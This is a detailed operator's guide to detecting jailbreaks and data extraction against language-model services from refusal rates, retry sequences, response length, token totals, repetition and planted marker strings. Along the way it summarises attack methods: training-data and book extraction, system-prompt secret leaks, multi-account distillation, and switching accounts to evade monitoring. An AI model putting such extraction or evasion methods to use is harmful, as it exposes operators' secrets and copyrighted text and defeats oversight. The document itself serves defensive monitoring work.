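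Classifiers disagree even when nobody is trying to fool them. *WildChat* compared two toxicity classifiers on the same user messages. One flagged 8.12% and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the researchers checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic. An operator using either classifier alone would have left many toxic messages out of its segment, and switching classifiers would have changed which messages the segment contained and probably its refusal rate.

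An operator should classify both the request and the response, and put an exchange in the segment if either belongs there. Instructions for making a weapon are about weapons however the user worded the question. But a segment built only from responses would lose many refusals, because "I can't help with that" doesn't name a topic. The operator should also record whether the request, the response, or both qualified. A growing number of exchanges in which only the response qualifies would be worth investigating, since it suggests that ordinary-looking requests are getting restricted answers.

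### Measuring one account

A single account makes few enough requests that a few jailbreaks can noticeably change its refusal rate. LLM Armor's example compares a customer's recent requests with the same customer's earlier ones. The model refused 10 of the 100 earlier requests and none of the 50 recent ones.

If nothing has changed, and each request still has an independent 10% chance of refusal, the probability of no refusals in 50 requests is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An operator with 10,000 such accounts would therefore expect about 52 of them to show this pattern by chance at each check, even though it looks like strong evidence for a single account.

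The 10% figure is also doubtful. An account with 10 refusals in its last 100 requests may have a lower long-run rate and have been refused more often than usual by chance. At a long-run rate of 5%, the chance of no refusals in 50 requests is 7.7%. If an operator selects accounts because they recently had many refusals, a lot of them will return to their normal rate without any jailbreak.

A user's requests are also not independent. Someone writing a crime novel might ask about poisons all afternoon and get ten refusals, then spend the following week on a spreadsheet and get none because the subject has changed. Retrying also clusters refusals, since one question asked four times can produce four of them. Long runs without refusals are therefore more common than the calculation suggests.

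LLM Armor's sample code, which sends an alert if a user's refusal rate is below a fixed 5% after 20 or more requests, is much less selective than the example. A user with an ordinary refusal rate of 2% has a 67% chance of getting no refusals in 20 requests, which triggers the alert. If the user got one refusal, the 21st request will probably trigger it, since one in 21 is 4.8%. The chance of an alert by the 21st request is 93%. In effect, the code detects people and programs that send many requests quickly.

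A better version of the account rule would compare requests on the same topic. If an account had 10 refusals in 12 requests about malware and then none in its next 12 malware requests, a change of subject couldn't explain the drop. Few accounts will have enough requests on one restricted topic for this comparison, but an operator would most want to examine those that do.

Account-level monitoring also relies on each person keeping to one account. An attacker can run the failed experiments on one account and use the working jailbreak on a new one, which has no history to compare against. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, show that misuse spread over several accounts can look harmless in each one. Monitoring is even harder on services without logins. Deshmukh and colleagues often found near-identical story prompts under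 different internet addresses, and thought the simplest explanation was one person switching networks.

### Refused, reworded, answered

A refusal rate leaves out useful information about the order of events within a session. tianpan.co's *The Bypass Vocabulary* (2026), a post for engineers, recommends looking for sessions in which the system refuses a borderline request, the user edits it, and the system answers the new version. It proposes measuring the share of quick retries on the same subject that succeed, and treating a rise as a sign that people have found wording that gets past the restrictions.

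This sequence is a clearer sign of a jailbreak than a falling refusal rate. It includes the refusal that the jailbreak overcame, so the operator doesn't have to guess what the system would normally have done. It is also unaffected by how many harmful requests arrive, because the operator starts from refusals and checks what followed. But the post gives no figures on how often the sequence accompanies a real attack, and the sequence can have many innocent causes.

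Most refusals on an ordinary day may be of allowed requests. In the invented service, these account for 1,990 of the 2,440 refusals, or 82%. If customers retried after these refusals and succeeded as often as attackers do after theirs, more than four in five sequences of a refusal followed by an answer would come from allowed requests. The real proportion could be higher, since a customer with an allowed request should find it easier to get an answer on the second try.

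Sometimes a trivial change in formatting is enough to stop a model from refusing. In an experiment reported in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 received the same forty digits, with the same possible answers, in two layouts. It refused none of the requests when the digits were written compactly, but 44% got a refusal in the "cyber" category when there were spaces between the digits. A user who removed the spaces after a refusal and tried again would have produced the same sequence as a jailbreak, a refusal followed by an answer.

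In other cases, the model first refuses because it says it can't do the task, rather than for safety reasons. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes students who rewrote their requests after ChatGPT said it couldn't do something. One student asked it to answer a job interview question in its own voice, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications or experience. Excluding capability refusals from the count, as Tenable says its detector does, removes these cases.

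People also supply context they should have given the first time. A novelist might explain that a scene is fiction, or a teacher what a lesson is for. tianpan.co concedes that such explanations are often true, and that a system that ignored them would fail legitimate users. Whether an answer given after a refusal is a problem depends on what the policy forbids. Any substantive answer breaches a policy that rules out a whole subject, but if the policy forbids only certain acts, such as writing usable instructions, a general discussion may be what the system should have given at first. Someone has to read the answer to tell whether it breaches the policy.

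Even a deliberate attempt to get round a refusal may not be a real attack. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused, often out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information. The survey dates from the summer of 2024 and relies on self-reports, but it suggests that an operator with many regular users should expect many retries.

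Finally, the user may not have changed anything. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found hundreds of pairs of near-identical prompts in chat logs where the same model had refused one and answered the other, and attributed one odd result to persistent users retrying. Nguyen and colleagues warn similarly about repeating harmful requests unchanged.

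Deshmukh and colleagues measured how often people asking for stories resend the same prompt unchanged. After a refusal of a sensitive prompt, 17% of the next prompts repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after an answer. For the average user, about 36% of the resends after a refusal avoided a second refusal. So an answer that follows a refusal doesn't show that new wording caused the model to answer.

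Their results also suggest that an operator should define a session to span more than one conversation. Among users who retried a prompt both in the same conversation and in a new one, 28% of retries in a new conversation avoided refusal, compared with 7% in the same conversation, probably because the earlier refusal was still in the model's context. When the researchers matched an edited prompt to its earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. A monitor that looks for the sequence within single conversations would miss nearly all such edits. It needs to link requests by account and time, perhaps over the two hours that Deshmukh and colleagues used for resends.

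An operator can compare refused requests that users reword with those they resend unchanged. If the reworded requests start to succeed more often while the unchanged ones succeed as often as before, the new wording is probably responsible, and someone should read a sample of the answers. If both succeed more often, the system has probably become more permissive. The comparison is imperfect because people who reword may be asking for different things from people who resend. It also can't detect users who arrive with a working jailbreak, since their sessions contain no refusal.

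## What a jailbreak does to response length

An answer to a harmful request is usually longer than a refusal because the answer has to include whatever the user asked for. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a refusal into a short, often formulaic statement that the model won't help and a rationale that explains why. The model can refuse with the statement alone.

Some models explain their refusals at length, however, and this depends heavily on how developers trained them. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), training on a fixed refusal produced refusals of about 17 words on average. Another training method produced much longer ones, which a judge model rated as equally safe. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal length also varies significantly within one model, depending on which demographic group the prompt mentions.

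An answer to a harmful question can also be short, such as a name or a line of code. Partial answers can easily be longer than plain ones because, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes, they may combine disclaimers and safer alternatives with harmful material.

### The VerbosityGuard study

The most detailed test of length as a jailbreak signal is *VerbosityGuard*, a 2026 draft that has not been peer reviewed. It comes from Failure-First, a research project that keeps a large collection of jailbreak test results. The study uses 1,751 responses from 51 models and 9 providers to jailbreak prompts. The 798 responses labelled as compliance averaged 1,356 tokens, and the 953 refusals averaged 857. The main analysis leaves out 421 partial answers, which averaged 941 tokens.

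The study uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) to measure how well length separates compliant responses from refusals. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen compliant response is longer than a randomly chosen refusal. An AUC of 1 means that every compliant response is longer than every refusal, 0.5 means that length is no better than chance at telling them apart, and a value below 0.5 means that refusals tend to be longer. The study's AUC is 0.651, so the compliant response is longer in about 65% of random pairs of one compliant response and one refusal.

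An operator has to turn this into a rule, such as flagging every response of at least a certain length. The study gives results for four thresholds:

| Threshold in tokens | Compliant responses flagged | Refusals flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 76% | 51% | 55% |
| 661 | 63% | 37% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 24% | 62% |
| 1,500 | 33% | 14% | 66% |

A threshold of 661 tokens gives the largest gap between the first two percentages. Even at that threshold, the rule misses more than a third of compliant responses and wrongly flags more than a third of refusals.

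Response length was a much better sign of a jailbreak on some models than on others. The AUC was 0.836 for OpenAI's models together and 0.887 for one of them, gpt-oss-120b, but only 0.482 for Qwen and 0.456 for Meta. The best threshold ranged from 269 tokens for Meta to 3,192 for DeepSeek.

An earlier report by Failure-First, using data from March 2026, found even wider differences. It compared the median lengths of compliant responses and refusals for 12 models. For gpt-oss-120b, the median compliant response was about 31 times as long as the median refusal. For Devstral 24B, it was about half as long, which the report attributes to the model explaining its refusals but answering with bare code. Two of the 12 models had shorter compliant responses than refusals, although neither difference was statistically significant. A model's parameter count didn't predict its ratio. The report advises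 against using one length detector for every model.

Structured output can also reverse the pattern. In a separate set of 205 tests on eight models, prompts asked for harmful content as data or code, and compliant responses were often shorter than refusals. An operator whose product mostly returns structured data therefore has little reason to treat a long response as a sign of a jailbreak.

### Reasoning tokens

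*VerbosityGuard* found that reasoning models' hidden reasoning was about as long before a harmful answer as before a refusal. Across 137 responses, it averaged 1,129 tokens before compliance and 1,110 before refusal, and its length distinguished the two barely better than chance (AUC 0.503). This overturned the project's earlier claim of a large difference.

The question is still open. With only 137 responses, the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.6. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports the opposite result, with longer reasoning before harmful answers.

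*VerbosityGuard* suggests that reasoning length carries no signal because whether the model complies or refuses is decided only afterwards, when it writes the visible response. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) contradicts this explanation, finding that the opening of the reasoning usually determines whether the model will refuse. For now, an operator shouldn't base an alert on reasoning tokens.

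### How reliable the results are

The study's labels are a weak point. Two language models graded the responses, and one, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, is very small. Where neither had graded a response, the study used a label from a keyword search. In a companion analysis, Failure-First reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.126 between the model labels and the keyword labels, which is barely better than chance. It adds that the models agreed with human judgment much more often, but gives no figure. Random labelling errors would make length look less useful than it is, but if the graders mistook long, detailed refusals for answers, the study would overstate its usefulness.

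The study also claims that the signal points in the same direction for all nine providers. This is true of mean length, which is higher for each provider's compliant responses than for its refusals. But Qwen and Meta have AUCs below 0.5, so a random refusal from either provider is more likely to be longer than a random compliant response from the same provider than to be shorter. The mean and the AUC can disagree in this way if a few very long compliant responses raise the mean. By AUC, only seven of the nine providers show the expected direction, and at least seven would do so about 9% of the time if each direction were equally likely.

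Neither exception is strong evidence on its own. Failure-First set a minimum of 20 responses of each kind per provider, but it had only 17 compliant responses from Qwen and 12 from Meta. With groups this small, the margin of error on each AUC is almost 0.2 either way.

The companion analysis also measured length in characters across a wider collection of 190 models and found the reverse, with compliant responses averaging 333 characters and refusals 1,006. Leaving out 7,893 responses from models whose safety training had been deliberately removed, which complied in about 217 characters each, only raised the ratio of compliant length to refusal length from 0.33 to 0.39. Failure-First concludes that operators should count tokens instead of characters. But the choice of unit can't fully explain the reversal, because a text with three times as many characters will normally have more tokens as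 well. The direction of the effect probably depends more on which models a study includes than on the unit.

### Why the error rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic

The most serious problem is that all 1,751 responses in *VerbosityGuard* are replies to jailbreak prompts, so the 37% false-positive rate is the share of refusals that reach 661 tokens. In a deployed service, nearly all the responses that a length rule could wrongly flag are ordinary answers, such as summaries, essays and code, which the study didn't measure.

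The draft warns that its error rates don't apply to production traffic, yet it estimates that a service with a million responses a day would need to send only about 370,000 to a more expensive classifier. This assumes that ordinary answers are no longer than refusals of jailbreak prompts. But in *ThinkSafe* (2026), responses to harmless prompts were consistently longer than responses to harmful ones, although those lengths include the reasoning.

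Even if the error rates carried over, most flags would be wrong. In the invented service from the previous section, the jailbreak leads the system to answer 300 harmful requests out of 100,000. At the 661-token threshold, the rule flags 63% of those 300, or 189. It also flags 37% of the other 99,700 responses, or about 37,000, so only about 1 flag in 200 is correct. Random sampling would find one harmful answer in every 333 responses, which makes the length rule only 1.7 times as good at finding them.

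At a higher threshold of 1,500 tokens, about 1 in 140 flags is correct, but the rule misses about 200 of the 300 harmful answers.

The true false-positive rate depends on how long the service's ordinary responses are. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, studied billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that output lengths usually fit an exponential distribution, in which longer responses become steadily rarer. With that distribution, the share of responses above a threshold is

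share above threshold = e^(−threshold ÷ mean length)

The table applies this formula to the 661-token rule and assumes that the rule still catches 189 of the 300 harmful answers.

| Mean length of ordinary responses | Ordinary responses flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 4% | 1 in 20 |
| 400 tokens | 19% | 1 in 102 |
| 600 tokens | 33% | 1 in 176 |
| 1,000 tokens | 52% | 1 in 273 |

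A length rule looks best on a service that normally gives short answers. But the 189 catches in the first row are probably too high a count, because instructions that keep ordinary answers short may also shorten harmful ones.

Response length varies a lot between deployed services. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that most outputs were between 10 and 1,000 tokens, with clear differences between models. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding assistants, the median output was only 252 tokens for Claude and 184 for Codex, because the assistants split their work into many short steps. An operator has to measure its own traffic before it can estimate how many false alarms a length threshold would cause.

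### Why the average barely moves

Instead of flagging single responses, an operator might watch the average length for the whole service. In the invented example, the jailbreak turns 250 refusals a day into answers. If each answer is 499 tokens longer than the refusal it replaces, as in *VerbosityGuard*, the change in the daily mean is

250 × (1,356 − 857) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 1.2 tokens

The average length also varies by chance from day to day. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual lengths divided by the square root of the number of responses. If the standard deviation is 600 tokens, the standard error for 100,000 responses is 600 ÷ √100,000, or about 1.9 tokens. The jailbreak changes the average by less than that, so nobody could see its effect on a chart.

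Even a jailbreak that defeated every refusal of a harmful request would be hard to detect from mean response length. The service normally refuses 450 such requests a day, and answering all of them would raise the mean by about 2.2 tokens. Raising it by three standard errors would take about 1,140 extra answers.

The standard error also understates the problem, because it is calculated as if users asked for the same mix of things every day. Xiang and colleagues found that one general-purpose model's average output was 18% shorter in the afternoon than at midnight. If the mean is 600 tokens, that difference is 108 tokens, almost 90 times the effect of the jailbreak.

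### Better ways to use length

**Upper percentiles.** The 99th percentile is the length that 99% of responses don't exceed. High percentiles like this one are more sensitive than the mean when a jailbreak produces extremely long answers. Suppose 100 ordinary responses a day are longer than 4,000 tokens, and a jailbreak adds 50 answers just over that length. The number of very long responses rises by half, which is about five times the variation expected by chance, while the mean rises by only about 1.6 tokens.

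Percentiles don't help detect a jailbreak if the harmful answers are only moderately long. If response lengths follow the exponential distribution with a mean of 600 tokens, about 8,200 ordinary responses a day exceed 1,500 tokens, and that number typically varies by about 87 by chance. Based on *VerbosityGuard*'s figures, turning 250 refusals into answers adds only about 48 responses over 1,500 tokens.

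An operator should count long responses over a period instead of reacting to each one. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 real prompts to study how much length varies for the same prompt. It modelled the results with a distribution that allows for occasional very long responses, so one long response may just be due to chance.

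**Length within sensitive topics.** The effect is much easier to see if the operator can separate out the 500 harmful requests. Before the jailbreak, the system refuses 450 and answers 50, and the average length is about 907 tokens. Afterwards, it refuses 200 and answers 300, and the average is about 1,156. *VerbosityGuard*'s figures imply a standard deviation of about 1,350 tokens for such responses, which gives a standard error of about 60 for the average of 500 requests. The rise of about 250 tokens is more than four times the standard error.

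The refusal rate for the same requests falls from 90% to 40%, which is a far clearer signal than response length. Both measures miss disguised requests. Length is more useful as a check on the refusal labels. If the measured refusal rate drops while the lengths stay the same, the model may be phrasing its refusals in a new way that the labeller misses.

Failure-First suggests flagging responses that are longer than the model's typical refusal for that category of prompt. If a model nearly always refuses questions about weapons in 20 to 60 tokens, a 900-token response is worth reviewing. This method works best where refusals have a fixed wording, and it needs a separate length threshold for each model and topic. It would miss a short harmful answer and flag an unusually thorough refusal. It would also flag most ordinary answers if applied outside sensitive topics.

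Response length is free to measure, but software that reads the text is also becoming cheap. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of writing a reply. The tests cover many kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception and privacy violations. A single general question to Jev beat both response length and a trained word-frequency classifier on 25 of 31 benchmarks. On the benchmarks where the paper compares prices, Jev cost 63 times less than the judge models. An operator that can afford to run such a model on every response has little need for a length filter, although Jev's probabilities still needed adjusting for each benchmark.

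### What else changes length

Length also varies for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks, so a group of unusually long responses could mean that the system is inventing facts. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), answers that contained made-up information tended to be longer than correct ones. Length alone detected the answers with made-up information with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 across three sets of factual questions and two small models, which is about as well as it detected jailbreaks in *VerbosityGuard*.

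Harder questions also produce longer output. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), output length predicted whether answers to open-ended mathematics problems were correct, with AUCs from 0.757 to 0.965. On multiple-choice questions, the AUCs ranged from 0.521 to 0.798, and the paper calls length "the least portable signal we measure." Output length can also depend on prompt length. *FineServe* (2026) found that for some models, especially smaller ones, the median output grew with the prompt up to about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens and then fell. A long jailbreak prompt could therefore change the length of the response just because the prompt is long.

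Length can make a detector look better than it is because it is related to so many things. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 simulated multi-turn attacks and trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.991, almost entirely because of the number of turns. Failed attacks always continued to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the turn count from the data made no difference, because other measurements also grew with each turn. When they compared only conversations cut to six turns, the AUC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700.

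Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found an even simpler flaw in CoSafe, a public collection of conversations. Every gradual attack in it has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so a program that only counts turns gets a perfect score. They gave attacks and harmless conversations the same number of turns in their own benchmark. An operator choosing a detector should ask the vendor how well length alone performs on the same test data. If length alone does almost as well as the detector, the detector may have learned little beyond length.

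## What data extraction does to response length

A jailbreak usually replaces a refusal with a longer response, but data extraction can make responses longer or shorter. The effect depends on what the attacker extracts and how many responses that requires.

### Memorised training text

Language models memorise some of their training text, and users can sometimes get them to reproduce it. In the best-known case, researchers spent $200 on queries to an early version of ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages that matched web text word for word, including some people's contact details (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*).

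A typical output repeated a single word several hundred times and then switched to other text, often nonsense and occasionally a copied passage. The longest copied passage had just over 4,000 characters, or about 1,000 tokens at the usual rate of four characters per token. Only several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, so most were shorter than an ordinary chatbot answer. The repeated word probably added more to the length of these responses than the copied text did.

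Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw in August 2023 and published after 90 days. In their acknowledgements, they thank the company for helping to mitigate the flaw but don't describe the fix. The attack didn't work on the other commercial models they tried.

Later models have also leaked training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Its best runs on the first Harry Potter novel recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. Providers have released newer models since the tests, so the study can't show how much today's models leak. Some of the tested systems were still vulnerable in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned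 the companies.

In the Claude run, Claude produced the book over 480 follow-up requests, with each response limited to 250 tokens, for a total of at most 120,000 tokens. An operator's log would show hundreds of consecutive responses of almost the same length, most of them probably cut off by the token limit. An operator might have become suspicious even earlier because of the number of requests, since it took 258 attempts to get Claude to start and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

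A model that is making up text can produce a similar log. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote 15 continuations with characters and plot elements from the novel, but none contained a copied passage long enough to count as extraction. Token counts alone can't distinguish such output from a real leak.

### System prompts

The length of a system prompt leak depends on whether the attacker gets the whole prompt or one secret inside it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and measured it at 6,973 tokens. A response that long would stand out on most services.

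They also report recovering the system prompts of 41 commercial models. The evidence for this claim is weaker because they had few originals for comparison and counted a recovery as successful if repeated attempts produced similar text. A model that repeatedly generated the same plausible but false prompt could pass that test. For models available only through their providers, recovery took 4.8 turns on average, so the leaked text may be spread over several responses.

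A response that leaks data can also be very short. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, placed a random 16-character code in the system prompt and told each model never to reveal it. They got the code from 296 of 363 models. In the paper's examples, a leak is 34 characters long and a refusal is 89, so an operator looking for long responses would be more likely to notice the refusal. They counted a model as leaking if it revealed the code even once, so the results don't show how often each model would leak.

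### Retrieved documents

When an assistant answers from documents its software has retrieved, the model can copy out only the retrieved text, so the leak has a maximum length. If the software supplies five passages of 300 tokens each, a complete copy is 1,500 tokens long. The operator can record this maximum for each request and look for responses that come close to it.

A leak doesn't have to be a complete copy. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) counts an extraction as successful if the output is close enough to the original document, even if some words differ. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares six attacks, one of which doesn't ask for verbatim text. Blocking suspicious requests was ineffective against that attack, and the responses to it may well be about as long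 as ordinary answers.

Someone copying a whole collection also has to keep reaching new documents, so the operator can count how many different documents the software retrieves for each account. A customer asking about a refund might need three documents. If the software retrieves 4,000 for one account, that account is worth investigating, regardless of how long its responses are.

### Bulk harvesting

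Some companies collect a model's ordinary answers in bulk and use them to train their own model, a practice known as distillation. It counts as data extraction only in a loose sense, because it doesn't have to reveal any hidden text, but it still shows up in records of response length.

The most detailed public account, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their volume, their repetitive prompts and their focus on a few valuable skills. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests. Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners to identify the companies.

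Anthropic doesn't list response length among the signs of data extraction. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which probably made the answers longer, but each prompt could look harmless on its own. Anthropic's account is an accusation against its competitors, and it includes no error rates for the detection methods.

### How little the average moves

Suppose a service sends 100,000 responses a day, averaging 500 tokens each, and the extracted responses replace ordinary ones. The table shows how four kinds of extraction would change that average and the attacker's own total.

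| Case | Responses | Tokens in each | Change in the service's average | Account's total in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system prompt | 1 | 1,500 | +0.01 | 1,500 |
| Secret key | 1 | 30 | −0.005 | 30 |
| Book in short pieces | 480 | 250 | −1.2 | 120,000 |
| Bulk harvesting | 2,000 | 400 | −2.0 | 800,000 |

Average response length rises in only one of the four cases, by a hundredth of a token. The two largest extractions lower it, so an operator watching for a jump would miss them. The average for the responses the attacker receives is little help either, because 250 or 400 tokens is an ordinary length for an answer.

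### Better measures

An account's total output is the clearest measure for large thefts. A customer who receives 20 responses a day of 500 tokens each uses 10,000 tokens. The book thief in the table uses 12 times as much, and the harvester uses 80 times as much. But a business that legitimately processes documents in bulk could use as much as either, so a high total is only a reason to investigate further.

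An attacker can also divide the extraction between accounts. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, or about 22 a day if spread evenly over 30 days, which looks like an ordinary customer's use. An operator therefore needs to combine the totals of accounts that share a payment method, an internet address or a prompt template. Even this can be difficult. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with those of unrelated customers.

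An operator can look for a single large leak by reviewing the longest responses each day, but how well this works depends on how long the service's responses usually are. If lengths follow the exponential distribution from the previous section with a mean of 500 tokens, about 5,000 of the 100,000 daily responses exceed 1,500 tokens, so a leaked prompt of that length would be hard to find among them. On a service with a mean of 150 tokens, only about five ordinary responses a day would be that long. A leaked prompt the size of Claude Code's would stand out on either service, because even with a mean of 500 tokens, an ordinary response would reach that length only about once in 11 days. Real traffic may include more very long responses than this distribution predicts.

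The stop reason in the log shows which responses reached the token limit. With a mean of 500 tokens and a limit of 1,000, about 13.5% of ordinary responses would reach it. The chance of five in a row would be about 1 in 22,000 if responses were independent. Real runs are more likely than that, because someone drafting a long report will also keep asking the model to continue, but a run of hundreds is rare enough to justify a review. Where customers can set their own limit, the operator has to log that too, or it can't tell that a 250-token response was cut off.

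An operator who measured repetition would have detected the outputs that Nasr and colleagues collected. To do this with little computation, the operator can compress each response, as a zip program does, and divide the compressed size by the original size. A word repeated 300 times shrinks to almost nothing. The operator can save this ratio and discard the text. Comparing responses with one another would have worked less well, because the model produced more than 93% of the memorised passages only once.

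NHIMG recommends a related measure, output entropy, which is how unpredictable the text is. It says entropy drops when a model repeats memorised or retrieved text. This may not hold, because a leaked contract's wording is about as varied as any other contract's. A drop may be easier to find in the probabilities the model assigned to each token, but the operator can check those only if the provider supplies them.

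Finally, the operator can compare the length of the response with the length of the question. A 3,000-token response is more unusual for a 12-word question than for a request for a full report. The operator has to count the user's latest message separately, because the logged input count also includes the system prompt, retrieved documents and earlier messages. Short requests such as "Write a business plan for a bakery" also get long answers, so it would be better to compare the response with the length that the request normally calls for.

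### Prompts meant to run up costs

Attackers who don't want the text also affect all of these measures. Protect AI's *The Cost of Being Wordy* (2025), a post by a security company, describes how attackers try to exhaust a model's resources by asking for enormous articles or thousands of repetitions. They want to slow down the service or run up its costs. The responses can be among the longest of the day, reach the token limit and repeat themselves, and they quickly increase the account's total.

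A request meant to run up costs usually asks openly for a huge amount of text, and the response contains nothing from the system prompt or restricted documents. Repetition alone isn't enough to distinguish this kind of attack from data extraction, because the training data leaks from ChatGPT also began with repetition. A response that repeats one word all the way to the token limit is probably just a waste of money, but if it breaks off into unrelated prose, someone should check where the prose came from.

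Protect AI says that such prompts "are not innocent requests", but an ordinary customer might well send one of its examples, which asks for a 400-page novel set in Japan in the samurai era. The operator can limit the cost without knowing the motive, because a cap on tokens per response and per account works in either case. The cap on each response does little against extraction, since the attacker can collect the rest in the next response.

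### Checking the content instead

Checking a response's text produces far fewer false alarms than checking its length. The simplest check searches for a marker string, a random sequence that the operator plants in the system prompt or in a document and that has no reason to appear in an answer. If it appears, text from the prompt or a document has almost certainly leaked. If each document has a different marker, the operator can also tell which one leaked.

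The secret code in Serpa and colleagues' audit worked much like a marker. Of their 300 captures, including four from models added later, 170 involved a language other than English, and the code still came out character for character. A random string has no translation, so searching for it can detect a leak that a search for English sentences would miss. However, the audit counted only exact matches, so it can't show how often a marker would come out altered. A leak can also omit the marker if the model paraphrases the prompt or reveals only part of it.

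The second check measures overlap, the longest run of words that the response shares with the system prompt or the retrieved text. Researchers who study memorisation usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr and colleagues chose this threshold by comparing new news articles with older training data. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared passage longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

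In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) explains why shorter matches are unreliable. Cooper, who worked on both of the training data studies above, criticises a paper that claimed to recover up to 85–90% of some books by counting matches of only five words. In Cooper's example, the method produces 30,000 outputs for a single book, which is so much text that everyday phrases are bound to match somewhere. An operator who applied a five-word rule to 100,000 responses a day would have the same problem. Cooper also warns against counting text that was already in the prompt. An operator would therefore need to exclude whatever the user supplied, or every customer who pastes in a paragraph for proofreading could trigger an alert.

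Quoting retrieved documents is often the assistant's job. For example, a shop's assistant should be able to recite the returns policy. When a response overlaps with a retrieved document, the operator therefore also has to check whether the user was allowed to see that document, and can't tell this from the length of the match.

A 50-token threshold also misses short secrets and reworded leaks. The operator can search for known keys and passwords directly, but rewording is harder to catch. Zheng and colleagues found that one recovered prompt scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 means identical, even though the wording differed. A prompt can also leak a few sentences at a time without any single response reaching the threshold, so the operator should add up what each account has received.

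Operators can also screen the requests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that links related questions within a session without using the responses. In tests with mixed traffic, it caught between 91% and 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless requests. At that rate, a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would get 3,400 false alarms. The detector doesn't cover attackers who spread their questions over several accounts.

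### What length still adds

An operator that isn't allowed to store conversations can still check each response for markers and overlap before deleting it. With these checks, the operator has little need to rely on response length to detect extraction of system prompts and retrieved documents.

An operator that rents a model can't check responses for memorised training text by comparing them with the training data, because it has no copy. Nasr and colleagues built a substitute from nine terabytes of web text, and the full analysis took three weeks on a very large computer. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they still found copied text in 150, whereas their collection had matched only 70. Few operators could run such a check, so repetition, runs of responses that reach the length limit and account totals are among the few signals they have. Operators also need account totals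 to detect bulk harvesting, because there is no protected text to search for.

Token counts are also useful after an incident. If an account received 12,000 tokens in total, it can't have received a word-for-word copy of a 100,000-token document. The operator can check this months later, even if it has deleted every response, and the result may help it decide which customers to notify.

This reasoning applies only to copied text. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) show that a secret in a model's prompt can subtly affect its answers to unrelated requests. They trained software to detect these effects and, in the best case, reconstructed 82% of four-digit secrets exactly, even though the model refused to reveal them when asked directly. Response length, formatting and word choice can all carry such information. The attacker must know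 how long the secret is, and two of the eight models resisted the attack for secrets of four digits or more. But the answers can leak a secret without being unusually long or short or containing any matching text, so the safest course is to keep the secret out of the prompt. Serpa and colleagues give the same advice about system prompts.

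## How to set a baseline and an alert threshold

To set a baseline, an operator chooses the segments to measure, a reference period with no known attack, and a time window such as an hour or a day. The operator then estimates the usual level and spread of each signal, sets alert thresholds, and tests the rule on past data to see how often the rule would have raised an alarm.

### Published refusal rates

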